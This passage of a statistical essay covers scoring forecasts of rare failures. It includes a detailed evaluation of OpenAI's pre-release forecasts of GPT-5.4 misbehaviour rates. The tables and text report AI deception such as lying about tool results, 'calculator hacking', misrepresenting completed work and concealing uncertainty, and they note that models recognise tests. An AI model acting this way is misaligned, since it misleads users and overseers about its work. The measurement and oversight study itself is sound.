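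If no case ever has more than a 1% chance of failing, even a forecaster who knows each case's true risk has a BSS below 0.01. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains more generally that a score close to the baseline's doesn't show that a model is useless, because the true risks may all lie close to the average.

Wheatcroft's second criticism is that skill scores are biased in small samples, because a ratio of two averages doesn't average out to the true ratio. In an example with ordinary numerical forecasts, two equally good forecasters should have a skill score of zero against each other, but the expected score after N forecasts is −2/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. Simulations with the Brier and log scores also showed a bias, while the difference between the two forecasters' scores had none.

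The third is that a proportion of the possible improvement has no useful meaning, since closing half the gap need not bring half the benefit. Wheatcroft would instead report the plain difference, which does have a meaning for the log score. In the example of 1,000 runs, the total log score of the forecaster who said 30% is 17.8 better than the base rate's, so the forecasts gave the actual pattern of failures and successes a probability 53 million times as high as the base rate did.

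The advice is less convincing for the Brier score. Readers can't interpret the difference of 0.0017 per run without knowing the base rate, and the ratio supplies that context. A sensible compromise is to use the difference to decide whether one forecaster beat another, and the ratio, with its divisor fixed in advance, to describe by how much.

### Matching the score to the forecast

| What the forecaster states | Main score | Reason |
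|---|---|---|
| Case forecasts, with at least one failure in a hundred or so | Brier score | It is bounded, and still sensitive enough |
| Case forecasts of rarer failures, with labels that people have checked | Log score, with forecasts raised to a registered floor | Relative errors stay visible |
| Case forecasts of rarer failures, with unchecked labels | Brier score | One false alarm can't decide the result |
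| Case forecasts for a decision with roughly known costs | Brier score over the plausible thresholds | It ignores decisions that nobody will make |
| Case forecasts for a mixture of common and rare failures | A separate score for each type | Common types would dominate an average |
| Rate forecasts | Log score of the observed count | It works even if no failure occurs |
| Estimates of a tiny probability that somebody can measure | SPB loss with α registered | It has a finite cost at zero and an explicit asymmetry |
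| At-least-one forecasts over many periods | Brier or log score | The probabilities are often not small |

An evaluator can score a rate forecast, such as the ones OpenAI made for GPT-5.4, by how probable it made the observed number of failures. If failures are independent, the expected penalty for a wrong rate is the number of cases times q ln(q/p) + p − q, where q is the true rate and p is the forecast rate. This is the same expression as for case forecasts. When nothing fails, a forecast of 3 failures receives a penalty of 3 and a forecast of 30 receives a penalty of 30. The Itakura–Saito loss, calculated with the observed rate of zero in place of the true rate, is infinite for both.

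The forecaster's purpose can justify departing from the table. Serafini and colleagues favour the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends it for high-impact, low-probability events such as drought in Britain. Both recommendations rest on how the log score treats forecasts at or very near zero. A team worried about ordinary underestimates, by a factor of about ten, needs a weight with α above 1.5, because the log score penalises those less than the matching overestimates.

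Paleka and colleagues advise reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, since none is adequate alone. Calibration is the weakest guide when events are rare. In their example, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners were elected rather than 10%, but is clearly more useful. The second forecaster's skill relative to the first is 0.14 on the Brier score and 0.43 on the log score.

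## Scoring predicted failure rates: OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a good example of how to score predicted failure rates. Williams and colleagues registered the forecasts and the score, used two baselines, published the result for every category and disclosed their mistakes. The forecasts beat one baseline but not the other, and the study's more favourable results depend on which categories are included.

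### Replaying conversations with the new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They drew a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, the preceding model. They kept each conversation up to the sampled message and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind is the share of responses flagged for it. After the release, the same graders checked about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026.

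Eleven categories cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment. The other nine mostly cover deception, such as misstating or inventing a tool's results (labeled "lying about tools" in the study).

Models often recognise purpose-built tests, and replaying real conversations avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in every traditional evaluation.

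The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, because the sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, the API and conversations with file attachments. The simulation covers only one response per conversation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the lowest measurable rate as about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### The registered hypotheses

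The registration contains three hypotheses:

- Across all 20 categories, the simulation forecasts better than a baseline that assumes each failure stays as common as it was with GPT-5.2.
- In nine categories of forbidden content, it forecasts better than a baseline fitted to Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour appears in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 responses or more.

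Models fail far more often on Challenging Prompts than in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 broke the harassment policy on 19% of the harassment prompts but on 0.056% of ordinary messages. To forecast real rates from test rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of both rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They fitted each category separately, so each line has two parameters and is based on three points.

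The registered score is the log score of the observed count. If graders flag K of N responses and the forecast rate is p, the score per response is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and the study averages it over the categories with equal weight. To avoid infinite scores, Williams and colleagues used (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N whenever they turned a count into a forecast or a baseline. No failures in 200,000 responses then becomes a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000. This precaution matters in practice: OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives GPT-5.2's rate of extremist content as exactly zero.

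For the first two hypotheses, they used an exact sign-flip test. If neither forecaster had an advantage, each category's difference in score would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore tries every combination of signs for these differences and counts how often their mean favours the simulation at least as much as the observed mean does.

The third hypothesis depends on the size of the sample. A failure that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 responses should appear about 20 times in 700,000, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new kinds of failure, the chance of missing at least one is up to 5%. This assumes that the automated audit catches every new kind that appears at least ten times. The audit found no new kinds, but the only evidence that it would catch them is one retrospective success, in which it detected a fairly common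 behaviour.

### Results against the two baselines

The simulation had a better log score than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its mean score was slightly worse, so the results do not support the first hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation did better than the Challenging Prompts fit in 6 of 9 categories and on the mean (p = 0.047).

The table gives the published rates per 100,000 responses. The last column is the simulation's log score minus the previous rate's, summed over 100,000 responses, so a positive number means the simulation did worse.

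| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Difference in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
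| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | +6.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Mentions being tested in its reasoning | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | −4.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | +3.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
| Claims to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | −1.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
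| Misrepresents completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | +0.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | −0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | −0.4 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | +0.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | −0.1 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | −0.01 |
| Sum | | | | +64.6 |

The Challenging Prompts fit is a weak baseline, so beating it is a modest achievement. Summed over its nine categories, the simulation's log score is better than the fit's by 55 per 100,000 responses, but repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have beaten the fit by 52. The fit did worst where the test had found no failures. GPT-5.4 passed every non-violent wrongdoing prompt, so the fit predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, none of the earlier models had failed a prompt, and the fit predicted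 0.1 when the real rate was 4.6.

Two of OpenAI's headline figures also need a baseline. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and observed rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast is off by a factor of 1.5. In the table above, the simulation has a correlation of 0.88 and a median error factor of 1.5, while using the previous rate as the forecast gives 0.87 and 1.5. Most of the correlation comes from knowing that some failures are much more common than others, which GPT-5.2's record already shows.

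### Calculator hacking under two scores

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is when a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000, or about 12 cases in 700,000 responses. The previous rate would have produced 77 cases, but about 246 occurred. The rate had tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error in the study.

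| Total over 100,000 responses | Previous rate (11.0) | Simulation (1.7) | Skill of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 35.193 | 35.199 | −0.00015 |
| Log score | 332 | 389 | −0.17 |

The BSS is practically zero, as expected for such a rare failure. Even a perfect forecast of 35.2 would have scored only 0.0002 against the previous rate. The log score shows a clear loss of 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ per response, or 57 per 100,000 responses. The Brier score also does not separate the two forecasters across all 20 categories combined, where the BSS is −0.0002.

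### Corrections made after the outcomes were known

Williams and colleagues first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found errors in both baselines. One was a mistake in the code for the Challenging Prompts fit, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The other was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

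Williams and colleagues report all three stages:

| Stage | Categories won against the previous rate | p | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts, registered baselines | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, corrected baselines | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The typing error accounts for the whole change in the comparison with the previous rate. The simulation's log score for fabricated facts is better than the baseline's by about 121 per 100,000 responses if the baseline is 74, but worse by 99.6 if it is 267.7. Across 20 categories, this changes the mean difference from 7.8 per 100,000 in the simulation's favour to 3.2 against it.

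None of the stages is a clean test. The March forecasts came from a less realistic simulation, the April analysis used faulty baselines, and the corrected analysis came after the outcomes were known. Williams and colleagues therefore say the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmatory. The data behind the previous rate already existed, so a second person could have caught the typing error before the outcomes were known.

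OpenAI expected real rates of forbidden content to be lower than the forecasts it published with GPT-5.4, because other safeguards operate alongside the model. The study later found rates higher than forecast in 10 of the 11 categories. Part of this gap may come from changes in measurement, since the system card gives GPT-5.2's rate of sexual content as 59.5 per 100,000 and the study gives 88.7.

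### A few categories decide the mean

For a given relative error, the log score penalty is roughly proportional to the failure rate, so equally weighted categories have very unequal influence on the mean. Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for 81% of the total absolute difference in the table, while all 11 categories of forbidden content together account for 7%. The simulation would have the better mean score if fabricated facts were excluded, but would trail by more than twice as much if lying about tools were excluded instead.

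Extremism makes up only 0.4% of the total, although its rate rose more in proportion than any other. An exactly correct forecast would have improved the sum by 2.5 for extremism and by 105 for fabricated facts, even though the simulation was off by a larger factor for extremism (3.5, compared with 2.5).

The labels for fabricated facts may also be among the least reliable. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false positives in this category. If this also happened with GPT-5.4, the measured rate in the category that most influences the result is partly an artefact of that removal.

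Different weights can change the winner:

| Weight given to each category | Better forecaster | Most influential category | Influence of extremism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as registered | Previous rate | Fabricated facts, 32% | 0.4% |
| Divided by GPT-5.2's rate | Previous rate | Calculator hacking, 49% | 14% |
| Divided by GPT-5.4's observed rate | Simulation | Mentions being tested, 33% | 5% |
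| 20 times as much for extremism, sexual content involving minors, violent wrongdoing and self-harm | Simulation, narrowly | Fabricated facts, 26% | 7% |

Dividing by GPT-5.2's rate makes relative errors count about equally and uses only information available before the release. The simulation still does poorly under this scoring because the calculator hacking forecast was so far off. Weighting by severity is also legitimate if the developer chooses the weights beforehand, but the four grave categories would need about 19 times the weight of the others to change the result.

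Dividing by the observed rate is not legitimate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that a proper score stops being proper when its weight depends on the outcome. Forecasters can then gain by exaggerating whichever outcomes carry the most weight. In the table, this weighting favours the simulation mainly because it gives extra weight to failures that became rarer.

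### Selecting categories by outcome

The study's most favourable result depends on leaving out categories because of how they turned out, which is an extreme case of weighting by outcome. Williams and colleagues looked separately at the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate than the previous rate was in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. For this comparison, they measured closeness by the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low.

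The previous-rate baseline predicts no change, so the categories whose rates changed most are the ones where it was most wrong. Because the chosen categories are those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the baseline is off by at least that much in all of them and by less in all the others.

A forecaster who can't tell the categories apart can score very well under this rule. Suppose 10 of 20 failure rates double, the other 10 stay the same, and a forecaster predicts doubling for all 20. This forecaster beats the previous rate on all 10 categories that changed and loses to it on all 10 that didn't.

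Lerch and colleagues show the same effect with simulated data. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster states the predictable part exactly, and another, the "extremist", always adds 2.5 to it. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the accurate forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12, and the better log score. The distortion disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, so it matters most for events that are hard to forecast.

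*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simple example from supermarket sales. If an item sold nothing on a given day, any forecast above zero was too high, however good the forecaster. Items that sold unusually well tend to look under-forecast for a similar reason. The remedy is to group cases by their forecasts and compare the average outcome in each group with the forecasts.

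The same remedy works here. In eight categories, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5:

| Categories included | Number | Simulation closer | Sum of log score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 | +64.6 |
| Observed rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 11 | 8 | −63.0 |
| Forecast differed from the previous rate by at least 1.5 times | 8 | 4 | +56.3 |

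When the simulation predicted a large change, its forecast beat the previous rate as an estimate of the actual rate only half the time. It was right for lying about tools, needless confirmation requests, mentions of being tested and violent wrongdoing, but wrong for fabricated facts, calculator hacking, harassment and claims of real-world experience.

Winning 8 of 11 categories is still weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who randomly nudged each previous rate up or down would win about half of the categories that changed, and would win 8 or more of 11 about 11% of the time.

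Williams and colleagues explain the contrast between the two groups by noting that many of GPT-5.4's failure rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and that the simulation has a fixed bias that matters mainly when rates barely change. OpenAI adds that large changes are the most important ones to forecast correctly before a release. This is a reasonable view, and a developer worried about sudden increases might accept a small constant bias. But a developer deciding whether to release a model knows only which changes the simulation predicts, and has to judge whether to believe those predictions, which were correct in 4 of 8 cases.

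The same selection affects the study's results on direction. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and had a Challenging Prompts result. Challenging Prompts got 7 right. Across all 27 cases, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses in the selected cases were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no direction.

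An evaluator who cares most about large increases can ask beforehand for the probability that each category's rate will rise at least 1.5-fold, then score the answers for all 20 categories. Lerch and colleagues recommend a similar approach, using weighted scores that emphasise chosen thresholds but still count every case. In their simulation, the accurate forecaster ranked first again under these scores.

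### Errors from the simulation and from changing traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Any gap between the failure rate in that replay and the real rate comes from the environment, since the model and the traffic are the same. If the rate also differs between the replays of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations, that difference comes from the traffic.

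The two error factors multiply to give the total error, so they can partly cancel. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking forecast, where the total error was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

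A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model itself. For harassment, that replay gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. Replaying the same traffic with GPT-5.4 gave 36.5. Multiplying that by 56.0/37.6 gives about 54, much closer to the 63.4 observed for GPT-5.4. Across the nine categories with published figures, this correction increases the simulation's lead over the previous rate from about 3 to about 10, in log score summed over the categories per 100,000 responses. However, it makes the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse. The correction was also calculated after the outcomes were known, so only a later release can test it properly.

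The GPT-5.5 system card does include such a check, comparing GPT-5.4's real failure rates with those estimated from a replay by GPT-5.4. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates.

Rates also vary within a single release. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The median variation within a release was larger than the median change between releases, but the largest changes between releases were larger than the largest variations within one. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, may explain some of the variation within a release.

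This affects the previous-rate baseline as well as the forecasts. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January, and the last of them took place nearly six weeks before the first GPT-5.4 conversation in the outcome sample. Williams and colleagues chose a long window to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent traffic might give better forecasts. More recent data could also make the previous rate harder to beat.

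### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public dataset of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time.

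Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but too rough to detect a doubling of the rate. The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with agents and tools, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. Raw errors in those six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have at most two user messages, which gives a model little opportunity to misuse tools.

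Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge deception. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). For a larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll report average errors of 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. The biggest loss was in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

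Neither study compares the WildChat forecasts with a baseline that repeats the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, that baseline was off by a factor of about 1.8 on average (the geometric mean of the 20 errors). If a developer publishes its current model's failure rates, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2, an outside evaluator will probably forecast the next model's rates better by repeating the published rates than by replaying WildChat. WildChat is more useful when no such rates exist, or for comparing models from companies that don't publish them.

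## When the base rate is estimated from a few past failures

A baseline that repeats the previous model's failure rate treats that rate as known. This matters little for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, because at 267.7 per 100,000 even a modest sample contains hundreds of failures. But if graders have seen a failure only twice, the true rate could easily be half or double the observed one, and a fair baseline has to account for that uncertainty.

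### From a count to a range of rates

Suppose graders find 2 failures in 50,000 past responses, or 4 per 100,000. A true rate of 4 per 100,000 would produce exactly 2 failures 27% of the time. But true rates of 2 and 8 would do so 18% and 15% of the time, so the count doesn't rule out either.

The beta distribution, with parameters a and b, is the usual way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Its density at a rate q is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The parameter a behaves like a count of failures, and b like a count of successes. If an evaluator's uncertainty starts as Beta(a, b) and K of N cases then fail, it becomes Beta(a + K, b + N − K).

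The evaluator still needs a starting distribution, or prior. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which in effect adds half a failure and half a success to the record. The mean is then

(K + ½) / (N + 1),

the estimate that Williams and colleagues used to keep their forecasts above zero. For 2 failures in 50,000 it gives 2.5/50,001, or 5.0 per 100,000. The distribution is Beta(2.5, 49,998.5), and the middle 95% of it runs from about 0.8 to 13 per 100,000. (In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 2.5, 49998.5) gives the lower end.)

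Another common choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and gives (K + 1)/(N + 2), or 6.0 per 100,000 in the example. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the uniform prior to estimate how often a component fails when needed, and calls its starting mean of one half "generally conservative". Overestimating risk is good when designing a car, but too high a base rate makes any forecaster who states a lower one look more skilled than they are.

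The Jeffreys estimate also tends to be too high when failures are rare, though less so than the estimate from a uniform prior. If a company has a 1% chance of an incident each quarter and keeps records for 12 quarters, the Jeffreys estimate averages 4.8% and the uniform-prior estimate averages 8.0%. The raw proportion is right on average, but it is exactly zero in 89% of such records, and a baseline of zero gets an infinite log score if an incident then occurs.

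The choice of prior matters most when there have been only one or two failures. With 10 past failures, the two priors give estimates within 5% of each other. The uncertainty in the rate shrinks more slowly. After K failures, the standard deviation of the rate, as a share of its mean, is about 1/√(K + ½), which is 63% after 2 failures, 31% after 10 and 10% after 100.

### One case and many cases

Uncertainty about the base rate doesn't change the best forecast for a single case. The expected Brier score of a forecast p, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², is linear in q, so averaging it over all plausible values of q replaces q with its mean. The same is true of the log score. A forecaster whose mean estimate of the rate is 5 per 100,000, with wide uncertainty, should therefore state the same probability for the next response as one who knows the rate is exactly 5 per 100,000.

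The spread of possible rates matters a lot when a forecast covers many cases that share one unknown rate. Suppose the true rate is either 1 or 9 per 100,000, with equal probability. The next response then has a 5 in 100,000 chance of failing. If the rate were known to be 5 per 100,000, the next 100,000 responses would have a 0.7% chance of no failures and a 3% chance of ten or more. With the uncertain rate, those chances are 18% and 21%, because the shared rate makes every response more likely to fail if it is high and less likely if it is low.

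### The predictive distribution as a baseline

A baseline for a count should therefore be a whole distribution of possible counts. If the rate is q, the probability of k failures in n future cases is C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases fail. Averaging this over Beta(a, b) gives the beta-binomial distribution,

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b).

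Here B(a, b) is the total area under q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1), and dividing this expression by B(a, b) makes it a density. Multiplying the original expression by q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k) adds k to the first exponent and n − k to the second, so the new area is B(a + k, b + n − k).

When failures are rare, a pocket calculator is enough to approximate these probabilities. The chance of no failures is close to [N/(N + n)]^a, and the chance of k failures is about the chance of k − 1 failures multiplied by (a + k − 1)/k × n/(N + n). With 2 failures in N = 50,000 past responses and n = 100,000 future responses, a is 2.5 and N/(N + n) is one third, so the chance of no failures is about (1/3)^2.5, or 0.064.

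| Failures in the next 100,000 responses | Probability if the rate is exactly 5 per 100,000 | Probability under the predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| 15 | 0.00016 | 0.0072 |
| 20 | 0.0000003 | 0.0014 |

Both columns have a mean of 5, but the probability of 15 or more failures is about 1 in 4,400 if the rate is exactly 5 and about 1 in 39 under the predictive distribution.

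This changes how much credit a forecaster earns. Suppose someone predicted that the rate would triple to 15 per 100,000, and 15 failures then occurred. That forecast gave the result a probability of 0.10, which is about 650 times the probability from the fixed rate but only 14 times that from the predictive distribution. The forecast still did better than both, but most of its advantage over the fixed rate came from treating an estimate from two failures as exact. Forecasters should also be free to state uncertainty about the rate, because someone certain of 15 would have given an outcome of 5 failures a probability of 0.002, compared with 0.099 from the predictive distribution.

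Uncertainty about the base rate matters more when the forecast period is long relative to the past record. Under the predictive distribution, the variance of the count is about 1 + n/N times what it would be with a known rate. If the past record is ten times as long as the forecast period, the variance rises by a tenth. In the example above, the forecast period is twice as long as the record, so the variance triples.

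The study of GPT-5.4 had an even less favourable ratio. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, of which about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The other three supplied about 200,000 each on average, which gives a variance factor of 1 + 700/200, or 4.5. For a failure with an estimated rate of 1 per 100,000, the previous-rate baseline expects 7 cases in 700,000 responses, with a standard deviation of 2.6 if the rate is treated as certain, or 5.6 after allowing for uncertainty in the rate. Their registered baselines were single rates, which hardly matters for fabricated facts but understates the uncertainty for the rarest categories. If the rate has changed since the earlier sample, the distribution should be even wider.

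An evaluator who scores cases one at a time can get the same baseline by updating the estimate after each outcome. Take a company with one incident in its last 12 quarters, for which the Jeffreys estimate is 1.5/13, or 11.5%. The estimate falls to 1.5/14 after one quarter without an incident, 1.5/15 after two and 1.5/16 after three. Multiplying the four chances of no incident gives a 64.4% chance of four quarters without one, the same as the beta-binomial formula. Keeping the estimate at 11.5% throughout gives 61.2%.

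*Understanding forecast verification statistics* (Mason, 2008) describes a similar procedure for testing weather models, in which a model is trained on the earliest years, forecasts the next one, and is then retrained with that year included. If forecasters may revise their numbers during the year, the baseline should be open to revision too.

### A verdict that reverses

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 5% chance of an incident at this company in each of the next four quarters. The company's own record gives a base rate of 11.5%. Suppose also that similar companies have had one incident in 74 quarters between them, which gives 1.5/75, or 2%. Here is the forecaster's BSS against several possible base rates:

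| Base rate | Where it comes from | BSS if nothing happens | BSS if one incident happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Similar companies, Jeffreys estimate | −5.25 | 0.05 |
| 8.3% | This company, raw proportion (1/12) | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| 11.5% | This company, Jeffreys estimate | 0.81 | −0.11 |
| 14.3% | This company, uniform prior | 0.88 | −0.14 |

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on inductive reasoning, works out the rule behind the last estimate. If one of n trials failed, then under a uniform prior the chance that the next trial fails is 2/(n + 2).

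After a year with no incidents, the forecaster looks very good when scored against the company's own record and very bad when scored against the record of similar companies. If one incident happens, both results reverse. The forecasts are the same in every row, and the scores are all calculated correctly.

The BSS values in the quiet-year column, such as 0.81 and −5.25, also exaggerate the evidence. When nothing fails, a constant forecast's Brier score is just the square of the stated probability, so the BSS compares 0.05² with 0.02² or 0.115². The probability of a quiet year was 81% under the forecast, 64% under the baseline from the company's own record, and 92% under the baseline from similar companies. A quiet year is therefore 1.3 times as likely under the forecast as under the first baseline, and 0.9 times as likely as under the second. Neither ratio is much evidence.

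### Averaged baselines, ranges and break-even rates

One remedy is to average the plausible base rates and score the forecast against the result. Giving equal weight to 2% and 11.5% produces 6.8%, and the forecaster then has a BSS of 0.45 if nothing happens and −0.03 if one incident occurs. The evaluator can register this baseline in advance and gets a single score against it. The average is also the correct probability for a single quarter if the two records are equally likely to be the relevant one. However, someone who sees only the 0.45 can't tell that a different weighting would have changed its sign.

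The averaging over possible base rates has to come before calculating the Brier skill score (BSS). Averaging the skill scores themselves gives absurd results, because base rates close to zero make the BSS hugely negative after a year with no incidents. For a company with one incident in 12 quarters, the average BSS over the beta distribution is minus infinity.

An evaluator can instead report the BSS over a range of plausible base rates. For this company, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.9% to 33%. Over that range, the BSS ranges from −29 to 0.98 with no incidents and from −0.21 to 0.07 with one. An evaluator who reports this is being honest about the uncertainty, but can conclude only that four quarters are too few to tell whether the forecasts beat the base rate.

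Ranges are more informative when there are more failures to score. In the invented example of 1,000 agent runs, suppose the base rate came from an earlier record of 4 failures in 400 runs. Its 95% interval is about 0.3% to 2.4%, a sevenfold range, yet the BSS of the forecaster who flagged 20 runs stays between 0.17 and 0.19. The BSS changes little because an error in the base rate affects the baseline's Brier score through the square of that error, which is tiny.

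The break-even base rate, at which the forecast and the baseline have the same score, shows directly whether the choice of base rate matters. If a share ȳ of the scored cases failed, a constant baseline b has a Brier score of ȳ(1 − ȳ) + (b − ȳ)². Setting this equal to the forecast's Brier score S gives

b = ȳ ± √[S − ȳ(1 − ȳ)].

If S is smaller than ȳ(1 − ȳ), there is no break-even rate, and the forecast beats every constant baseline. This holds for the forecaster who flagged 20 runs and for the best forecaster on AlignmentForecastBench. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts on the same benchmark scored 0.206 and have break-even rates of about 4% and 40%. They beat a constant forecast of 50% but lose to any constant between the two break-even rates, so even a rough estimate of the base rate would beat them.

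In the four-quarter example, the break-even rate after a quiet year is 5%, the same as the forecast. After a year with one incident, the break-even rates are 5% and 45%, and the forecast loses to any constant between them. The dispute about skill is therefore about whether the company's true quarterly rate is above 5%. The probability that it is comes to 75% based on the company's own record and 6% based on the record of similar companies.

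The break-even rate depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, so it is much harder to manipulate than a chosen baseline. *Do High Skill Scores Mean Good Forecasts?* (Mason, 2007), a conference talk presented as a guide to overselling forecasts, puts the choice of score and reference at the top of its list of tricks. A sensible practice is to register one averaged baseline for the headline figure and publish the break-even rate beside it.

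### Choosing among reference classes

The company's own record and the records of similar companies are two reference classes, or sets of past cases from which to take a base rate. The company's own record is more relevant but contains fewer failures. If it can be expected to contain F failures, its observed rate typically has a relative error of about 1/√F. A large, broader class has little random error, but its rate may differ systematically from the company's true rate. The broader class is likely to give the better baseline if that relative difference is less than about 1/√F.

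The broad class's rate can be off by about 70% and still forecast as well as the narrow class's rate when the narrow class has two expected failures, but by only 10% when it has 100. A developer who has seen a failure twice with the current model should consider drawing on data from earlier models or similar products, while one who has seen it hundreds of times should use the current model's own rate. But nobody knows how far off the broad class's rate is, and a narrow class with few failures has too little data to measure the error.

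Evaluators don't have to choose one class, since they can use the broad class as a prior for the narrow one. If the broad class has rate μ and counts as c cases, the combined estimate is

(cμ + K) / (c + N).

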